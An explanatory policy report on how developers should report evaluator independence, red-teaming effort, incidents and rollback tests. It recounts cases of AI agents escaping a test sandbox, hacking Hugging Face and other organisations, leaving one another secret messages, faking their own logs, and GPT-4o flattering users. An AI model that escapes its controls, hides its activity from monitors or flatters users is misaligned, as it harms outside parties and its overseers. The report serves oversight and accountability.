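AEF-1 goes beyond disclosure and sets conditions that an outside evaluation should meet. It is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of organisations that test AI. The developer of the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest through a checklist. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes how it applies it:

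- It asks for a version close to the released one, and for another without safety filters or safety training.
- It states publicly when its access was too limited to assess something relevant.
- It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and conclusions.
- Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable findings.
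- It states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The last practice is particularly important for red-teaming, because much of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject but shows how much readers may be missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR's terms allowed it to disclose this to readers.

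The checklist has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that its employment question covers only evaluation staff who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can correctly answer no. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment while one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period, such as 48 months at *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor.

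The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter on the second point. Its signatories want no frontier company to own or govern an evaluator that works inside AI companies, or to have other significant business with it. The first point is easy to fix in a schema, where the independence field could cover employment, consulting and job offers over the previous four years, including any offer still open. The field would then show that one of B's testers used to work at B, which AEF-1's question about current employment would miss.

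Reports should define payment just as broadly, so that it includes free access to models. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for research, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it is never paid money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Disclosing the access would let readers see this dependence, but removing it would require a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

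Regulators have not settled who is qualified to do the testing either. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise the AI Office on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators under the Code. Until regulators agree on a standard, a schema can include testers' years of relevant experience by subject, with names withheld where testers need privacy.

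### Security theatre and idle hours

In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and co-authors reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature, and found little agreement on what the term meant. The exercises had different and often vague purposes, involved different people and resources, and led to different decisions. The paper argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, which is the use of measures that look protective but don't make anyone much safer.

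Later evidence from the UK AI Security Institute partly answers this. The institute attributes the progress on biological misuse to several new layers of safeguards and to greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Its figures can't separate the two causes, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that red-teaming is only for show. Progress was much more limited outside biology, which supports Feffer and co-authors. A developer that advertised its seven hours on biological requests as proof of general safety would be doing what they warned against.

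Detailed fields can't ensure that testers looked for the harms that matter most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The schema could at least require developers to state in advance which decision a red-teaming exercise will inform. Developer A's testers stopped because the release date had arrived. If A had no plan to delay the release if an attack succeeded, its 200 hours of testing could not have protected the first users.

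If a regulator praised high totals in the hours field, a company could leave testers logged in with little to do. A skilled team that broke the system in 10 minutes would also appear to have made less effort than a poor one that spent a month finding nothing. Counting only the hours in which the logs show attempts would help a little, though testers could still make pointless attempts. Reporting the time to the first success would instead give developers a reason to hire weak testers, because a developer looks better when its testers are slow.

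Planted weaknesses would be a better check on both. Before the exercise, an auditor could weaken a few safeguards in a private copy of the system and have the team attack that copy as well, without telling the team what had changed. The developer would then report how many of the planted weaknesses the team found and how long it took. If A's engineers found one out of five, readers would know to give their 300 failed attempts little weight, however many hours they had worked. The auditor would need to vary how hard the weaknesses are to find, because a team that finds only obvious flaws could otherwise get a perfect score.

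## Incident counts: what to count, over how much use, and who finds out

An incident count seems to be the most direct safety figure a developer could publish, because it records what a system has already done, while tests and red-teaming give evidence about what it might do. To make the count meaningful, a regulator has to define an incident, compare the number of incidents with the amount of use, and estimate how many incidents the developer never noticed.

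### What the law counts

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), it is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
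- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Before passing SB 53, California's legislature narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm. For example, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident unless someone is hurt.

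In the EU's AI Act, "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

| | Deadline for the first report | The clock starts when the developer |
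|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

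All four of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one and reports it the next morning has met them all.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters and was running the models as agents confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and they broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

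KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. An alert about activity on OpenAI's own network followed on 19 July. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the breach fell outside SB 53. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply.

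Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through that category condition by condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought deception was arguable, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide it. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet, in their view, was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach hurt nobody and cost fairly little.

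Evidence of deception came later, in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the incident met the deception condition, but does little to show that it met the one on catastrophic risk. KQED reads the exception for evaluations more broadly, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Counts won't be comparable when careful readers disagree about two or three of the definition's conditions. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a report is supposed to start the investigation, but a developer often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk, as the definition requires, until someone has investigated.

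In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI reportedly gave notice within about a day of making the connection.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, and that the Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, is not binding. Some lawyers also argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted this for tests that stay inside the test environment, but said that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the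 EU market.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that by October the Commission considered the information the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. At that point the Commission had not found a violation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation, but the state's incident form played no part in prompting it.

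### How other incidents came to light

Several other incidents from 2026 became public late, some only because outsiders found them. The dates come mostly from Fischer and Presta, Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

| Incident | How it came out | Delay | Source |
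|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German developers' wiki as a message board, from 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers traced the edits | Nearly four months from the first edits | Infobae |
| An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it | Fischer and Presta |
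| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google confirmed it when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | Nearly two months | Fischer and Presta |
| A Claude model filed 20 incomplete applications on a live US visa site, in May and August | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October | Up to five months | Hoefer |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October | About two months to detect | Hoefer |

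The Medicare delay is longer if the count starts from the breach. Information Age reported in November that the agent gained access in June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

OpenAI has also begun to publish a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The list goes beyond what any law requires, but OpenAI decides what goes on it and when, so nobody can use it to work out how often its agents misbehave.

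Anthropic's first disclosure shows how easily incidents can go unnoticed in a company's own records. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, which it announced on 30 July. Without the review, its incident count for those runs would have been zero. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

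When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its controls. KQED warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. Cases at Meta and Google have since become public, which is good evidence that a developer's silence is a poor indicator of its safety.

### Near misses and the weeks before the breach

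Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several chances to intervene. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- **8 May.** During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.
- **26 May.** Other agents succeeded, helped by notes they had left for one another on the service. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.
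- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI blocked that route and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out through a different flaw.

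None of these events would be reportable under the state laws. Federal guidance from October 2026 uses wider definitions, though compliance is voluntary. As Hoefer describes it, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance leaves out cases where an attacker directs the agent, for example with a hidden malicious instruction, because their cause and remedy are different.

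By these definitions, only the failed attempt of 8 May was a near miss, and the three later events were incidents. A developer that had to file a record for each event would have named the same package service in four records within two months. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Filing records would at least have shown the pattern to someone who was not trying to finish the test. It would not have guaranteed an earlier response, since the people who handled the June alert knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

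Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, opens its seven recommendations with the two changes this history suggests: making near misses reportable, and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include near misses, defining an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm.

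"Could have" covers a great many events. Agents often try things they shouldn't, and a regulator would learn little from receiving every blocked request. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. This is sensible, but two engineers looking at the same log may disagree about what is unexpected, so a schema needs a cruder rule that both would apply the same way. The following severity classes are illustrative.

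| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, near miss | An uninstructed attempt to cross a boundary, which a single control or luck prevented | Probably the attempt of 8 May |
| 1, contained | An agent crossed a boundary, with no effect outside the developer | The loss of the package service, found on 5 July |
| 2, external | Someone outside the developer was affected | The Hugging Face breach |
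| 3, severe | Death, serious injury, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Theft of weights that leads to a death |

Incidents are classed by what happened, because disputes about what might have happened are hard to settle. This puts a near miss with a biological weapon in the lowest class, along with minor faults such as a failed attempt to open a spreadsheet. The record should therefore have a separate line where the developer describes the worst plausible outcome in its own words.

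### What to record about each incident

The state incident forms have only four items. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a fuller set, drawn partly from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It includes the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The EU is closer to CSET's proposal than the states are. In November 2025 the Commission published a template with set fields for serious incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

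CSET wrote its list for all kinds of AI incidents. For a frontier developer, Arnold and Llerena's unanswered questions about Hugging Face usefully supplement it, because they concern how well the company handled the breach: how it detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen anything similar before, and how quickly it told the people affected. The table turns both lists into illustrative fields and fills them in from OpenAI's published account.

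| Field | Entry for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Severity class | 2, external |
| Stage (training, testing, internal use or release) | Testing, with safety filters off |
| How detected | The victim found the intrusion first; OpenAI's monitoring flagged related activity on its own network |
| Days to detection | 11, from the agents reaching the internet to the alert |
| Days from detection to notice | 1 to the victim, 2 to the public |
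| Related earlier events | 8 May, 26 May, 27 June, 5 July |
| Cause | Unknown flaw in the package service; agents seeking answers to their test |
| Fix | Test disabled, package service removed from the research environment, research model shut down |

OpenAI appears to have been quick to give notice but slow to detect the incident, a difference that a single "response time" figure would have hidden. The 11-day figure also depends on the starting point, and would fall to eight days if counted from the first confirmed compromise of Hugging Face's systems, on 11 July. The definition should start the count at the agent's first action outside its permitted boundary, since a log can show when that happened. Rollback tests should measure how long the developer then takes to halt the system.

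The schema must also define a single incident. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages of the German wiki to 3,103 agents, which could count as one incident or several thousand, depending on the rule. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The best rule seems to be one entry for each chain of events with a common cause, with separate figures for the number of agents and the number of outside organisations affected. A developer could still merge unrelated events to keep its total down, so an auditor should check a few of the largest entries.

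Two of GovAI's recommendations concern the evidence behind such a record. One is to attribute agents more reliably, so that a victim can find out whose they are. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn that the agents were OpenAI's until five days later. The other is a rule on which data developers must preserve. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a reason the Commission gives for preserving data is that by the time a provider learns of an incident, the information that pointed to it is often scattered, overwritten or lost. Agents that fake their own logs make this worse, so the logs should be stored where the agents can't write to them.

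### Why a bare count misleads

Suppose two developers, A and B, each publish a count of incidents in classes 1 to 3 for the same year. A reports 12 and B reports 4. A journalist would probably conclude that B is three times as safe.

The exposure, meaning the amount of use over which each developer counted, changes this. A's agents took 2 billion actions in the year and B's took 200 million. Now suppose, too, that A detects 60% of its incidents and B only 20%. The corrected rate is:

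incidents reported / (exposure × share detected)

| | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 4 |
| Agent actions | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Reported rate, per billion actions | 6 | 20 |
| Share of incidents detected | 60% | 20% |
| Estimated true number | 20 | 20 |
| Corrected rate, per billion actions | 10 | 100 |

B's raw incident count is a third of A's, but its rate per unit of use is just over three times A's. After the correction for detection, B's rate is ten times A's, because both companies probably had about 20 incidents and B had them in a tenth of the use.

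Counts this small are very uncertain. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is about 1 to 10 for a count of four and about 6 to 21 for a count of 12. Before any correction for detection, A's rate could therefore lie between 3 and 10 per billion actions and B's between 5 and 51, so the ranges overlap. If the two systems were equally safe, B would have at least four of the 16 incidents by chance about one time in 20. The reported rates therefore suggest that B is worse but do not prove it. Real incidents also cluster, as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another show, and clustering widens the true ranges.

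The correction for detection is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on the share of incidents that monitoring catches, which nobody observes directly. An auditor could estimate that share by staging incidents without warning. If B's monitoring caught 10 of 50 staged incidents, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. B's corrected rate could then be anywhere from 59 to 200 per billion, before allowing for uncertainty in the count of four. Monitoring may also catch a smaller share of real incidents than of staged ones, because auditors can only stage the kinds of incident they have thought of.

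Incidents found by outsiders give a second estimate of a developer's detection rate. If outsiders independently found five incidents at A, and three were already on A's own list, A's detection rate would again come out at 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The method also over-represents incidents that affect the outside world, because outsiders can't see the rest. The estimate is still useful because it costs the developer nothing and the developer can't easily influence it.

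The unit of exposure also needs a definition. Agent-hours are simple to record, but a faster model does more in an hour. Actions match the risk better if the schema defines an action, for example as a single tool call, though an agent can write one script that does the work of a thousand calls. Developers should report exposure separately for each stage, because an action in a hacking test with the filters off carries a very different risk from an action in a customer's spreadsheet. Otherwise, a company that tested more thoroughly would look careless because it ran more of the dangerous tests.

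A regulator could reasonably publish the incident count, the amount of use and the estimated share of incidents detected side by side, with a range for each rate and no ranking. The ranges would narrow over several years as the totals grew, as long as the definition of an incident stayed the same.

### The incentive not to look

If B improved its monitoring until it caught 60% of its incidents, as A does, its count would rise from four to about 12. Its published record would look three times worse, even though its systems would be no more dangerous and its managers would know more about them. A company that cut its monitoring would improve its record. Any schema that publishes incident counts has this flaw, and it gets worse as people pay more attention to the counts.

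Lawsuits add to the problem because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report sets out what engineers knew and when. One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that limits the use of a report against the company that files it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Kolt and colleagues also proposed protection from liability, along with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

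A safe harbour could let a careless company escape liability. Hugging Face, which did nothing to deserve the breach, should not lose a claim for its costs because OpenAI filed a report. To prevent this, the safe harbour could bar courts only from using the report as evidence, so that the victim could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The protection should also lapse if the company reported late or left out something it knew. It is uncertain how much difference a safe harbour would make. Fischer and Presta argue that American computer-crime law, which requires proof of intent, may not apply to a company whose agents act on their own. If so, bad publicity may deter developers more than liability does, and a safe harbour would not protect them from it.

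American aviation's confidential reporting system collects many accounts of near misses that few people would volunteer under their own names. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

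The aviation scheme would need adapting for AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone in the industry might guess which company a report was about. The scheme also protects individuals, whereas the state laws put the duty to report on companies. The nearest equivalent now is the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, which lets engineers and contractors report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A confidential channel would suit near misses and contained incidents best, because anyone outside the company who is affected by an incident ought to know who caused it.

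The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that a mechanism that confuses them may serve none of their purposes. Other developers need to hear about a flaw in a package service within hours, with enough detail to fix their own services, while a regulator comparing companies can wait for a complete record. Arnold and Llerena would similarly let a company file a simple notice of a serious incident first and the full report once it has dealt with the event.

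### Reporting the effort to detect

A schema can also reduce the incentive directly by requiring developers to report how thoroughly they looked for incidents. Useful fields include the share of agent actions that a monitor examined, the share of staged incidents it caught, the number of past runs the company reviewed, and the share of incidents that outsiders found first. B's four incidents would then appear beside a detection share of 20%, and a developer that improved its monitoring would report a higher detection share along with more incidents.

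These fields reward effort, which doesn't guarantee that a developer will find incidents. A monitor can examine every action and still fail to recognise an incident, so the staged incidents matter more than the share of actions examined. Random checks of old logs can easily miss rare incidents. If each of Anthropic's three cases involved a single run, an auditor who sampled 10,000 of the 140,000 runs at random would have had only about a 20% chance of finding at least one. It would be far more efficient to search every run for a particular sign of trouble, such as contact with an outside address from a test that should have had no internet access.

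Outsiders need somewhere to send what they find. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. The state laws partly do this by letting members of the public report a critical safety incident. But under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and the other two states make the same distinction. Outsiders found the activity on the German wiki, so the public's reports deserve at least a brief review.

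Someone other than the developer has to establish the cause of the most serious incidents. CSET wants an independent investigative agency, and GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate after the Hugging Face breach, but it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their findings on the agents' behaviour were valuable, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of what it knew in May and why it carried on.

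GovAI's last recommendation is that developers should have to plan fixes for what failed, that someone should check the fixes, and that the lessons should reach the rest of the industry. A schema could apply this in its "fix" field, where a developer would enter the planned change, the date it took effect and the result of a test that tried to repeat the incident. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July shows why the test should try routes besides the original one. The repair blocked the flaws that the agents had used until then, but the agents were on the internet again within three days.

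## Rollback tests: showing that a release can be halted or reversed

When a repair fails or none is ready, a developer has to stop the system or go back to a version it trusts. In a rollback test, the developer rehearses doing this. No current law requires these tests.

The term covers four actions, and a developer that can do one of them may be unable to do another.

| Action | Effect | What the developer needs in advance |
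|---|---|---|
| Halting a running job | Stops a training run, test or agent in the middle of its work | A central record of running jobs, and a stop switch that does not rely on the job's own code |
| Withdrawing a model | Removes the model from everyone who uses it | A list of every place where the model runs |
| Restoring an earlier version | Moves users back to an older system | The old weights, prompt and filters, and spare computing capacity for the switch |
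| Restricting access | Keeps the model running for fewer people or with fewer tools | Separate controls for each group of users and each tool |

Developers often combine these measures. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after the model took actions users had not authorised. The company added tests based on the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored the model with restricted access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

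All four actions also need someone with the authority to order them. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person panel at OpenAI, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of new systems it finds unsafe. A committee is well suited to decisions about planned releases, but if an agent is breaking into another company's servers on a Sunday night, an engineer on duty has to be able to stop it without calling a meeting.

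A company that can stop may still choose not to. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. A rollback test measures only whether a company can halt or reverse a release, so the conditions for doing so belong in the safety framework.

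### What to record about a rehearsal

The following fields are illustrative. The invented developer B is rehearsing a return to the stricter chemistry filter it had before its last change.

| Field | What the developer enters | Developer B's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Last rehearsal | Date, action and system versions | 3 June; restored 7.0-112 in place of 7.0-113 |
| Scope | Share of live use covered | One region, with 8% of use |
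| Announced | Whether staff on duty knew beforehand | No |
| Time to decide | From the first alert to the order | 52 minutes |
| Time to take effect | From the order until 95% of requests in scope go to the intended version | 4 hours |
| Share of deployments reached | Separate installations in scope that had switched after 24 hours | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| What failed | The developer's own account | Two installations run by a reseller did not switch; the duty manager was unsure she could give the order |
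| What was fixed | Each repair, and the result of a repeat rehearsal | Reseller's installations now switch with B's; duty managers have written authority; second rehearsal took 9 minutes to decide |

The time to decide and the time to take effect need separate fields because a delay in deciding usually does more damage than an equal delay in switching. If B handles a million requests an hour and moves them to the older version at a steady pace over four hours, about two million requests will still reach the faulty version after the order, since on average half the traffic has yet to move. Each extra hour of switching exposes another half a million requests to the faulty version, while each extra hour of deciding exposes another million.

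If staff know about a rehearsal in advance, the right people will be at their desks, so the time they take to decide will be a poor guide to a real incident. A rehearsal on spare test servers can show that the procedure works without showing that it reaches any customers.

Even 12 successful rehearsals in a row, or three years of quarterly tests, rule out only a failure rate above about 22% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for failed attacks in red-teaming. Rehearsals are more useful for finding faults, such as B's confusion over who could give the order, than for proving reliability, so a regulator should be wary of a developer whose "what failed" field is always empty.

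### The GPT-4o reversal

There is little direct evidence on rollback rehearsals at AI companies. The two best-documented cases are a real emergency and a company's description of its own stop switch, neither of which is a rehearsal.

The emergency came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

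OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the release and rollback. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty update for about five days, mostly before the rollback began.

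OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The update did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. They would also have been a poor way to detect the problem after release, since users who enjoy flattery have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

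The 24-hour rollback shows that OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could restore it across a very large service. OpenAI could probably have reversed the release faster, because it used some of that time to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The prompt change was a quicker remedy, but OpenAI did not publish a measure of how much sycophancy the change removed.

Ordinary software can be quicker to reverse than a model. In July 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty code change that had disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Replacing a model is probably slower because many servers have to load different weights while others carry the traffic. Two cases are too few, however, to establish a typical time for either kind of rollback.

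The details of the GPT-4o case are public only because OpenAI wrote about it twice. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, likening it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). A common schema would have required OpenAI to disclose the times and the missing test in the first account.

### The 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the limit at 35 seconds from the decision to stop a job to the end of its model output, and OpenAI repeated the figure in a broader safety statement on 18 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains how the system works:

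1. When a job starts, it obtains an identifier from Control Room.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request to a model.
3. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
4. After a stop order, every engine refuses further requests from that job, whichever model it asks for.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the system stores permissions temporarily to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

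The switch does not depend on each experiment's code, which many researchers write and often change. It also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection already covered all research jobs that used frontier models.

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. In September, before OpenAI announced the system, an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have helped little if they had taken as long to decide. The schema could therefore also include a field for whether a job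 stops by default when nobody clears an alert within a set time.

The 35-second figure also covers only research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it offers to the public, but Diario TI notes that the company gave no times for those systems. The 24-hour figure is for replacing a model while hundreds of millions of people went on using the service, whereas Control Room only has to cut off a job. The two figures therefore do not show that OpenAI cut its reversal time from 24 hours to 35 seconds.

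OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An auditor could fill part of this gap by ordering unannounced stops of a few harmless jobs and timing how long each stop takes.

### Recovery tests in finance and software

Some industries have to practise recovery. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most financial firms to test their plans for recovering from computer failures at least once a year. Such a rule ensures that firms run tests, but it is not evidence that real outages become shorter.

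Software companies have also automated part of the work. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes the method at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for other websites. Cloudflare releases new code in stages and watches signals such as the share of requests that end in a server error. If the signals get worse where the new code is running, the system restores the old code without waiting for a person. Engineers replay data from past incidents to find out how quickly the system would react. A batch of these replays used to take about 30 hours and now takes two.

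An AI developer could easily copy the replays, for example by running its current monitors on records from April 2025 to see on which day they would have raised an alarm. Automatic reversal is harder to copy, because a computer can count server errors but a flattering answer looks like a normal one. OpenAI's measurements had mostly looked good. Automatic reversal would suit a sudden rise in crashes or blocked answers better than a gradual change in a model's character.

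In December 2024 a new monitoring service at OpenAI overwhelmed the control plane, the software that manages the company's servers. ChatGPT and other services were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours, according to the times given in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. A secondary account by BestHub, a technical blog, adds that engineers could not roll back quickly because they needed the control plane to do it, and lists a lack of recovery drills among the causes. Some rollback rehearsals should therefore take place with the usual management tools switched off.

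Before the other outage, a protective mechanism had suspended some changes to how OpenAI divided computing capacity among its models, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the suspension ended, the changes all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. OpenAI said the disruption lasted about 30 minutes. A rehearsal should continue until normal service has resumed, and the developer should record that time as well.

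### Where rollback fails

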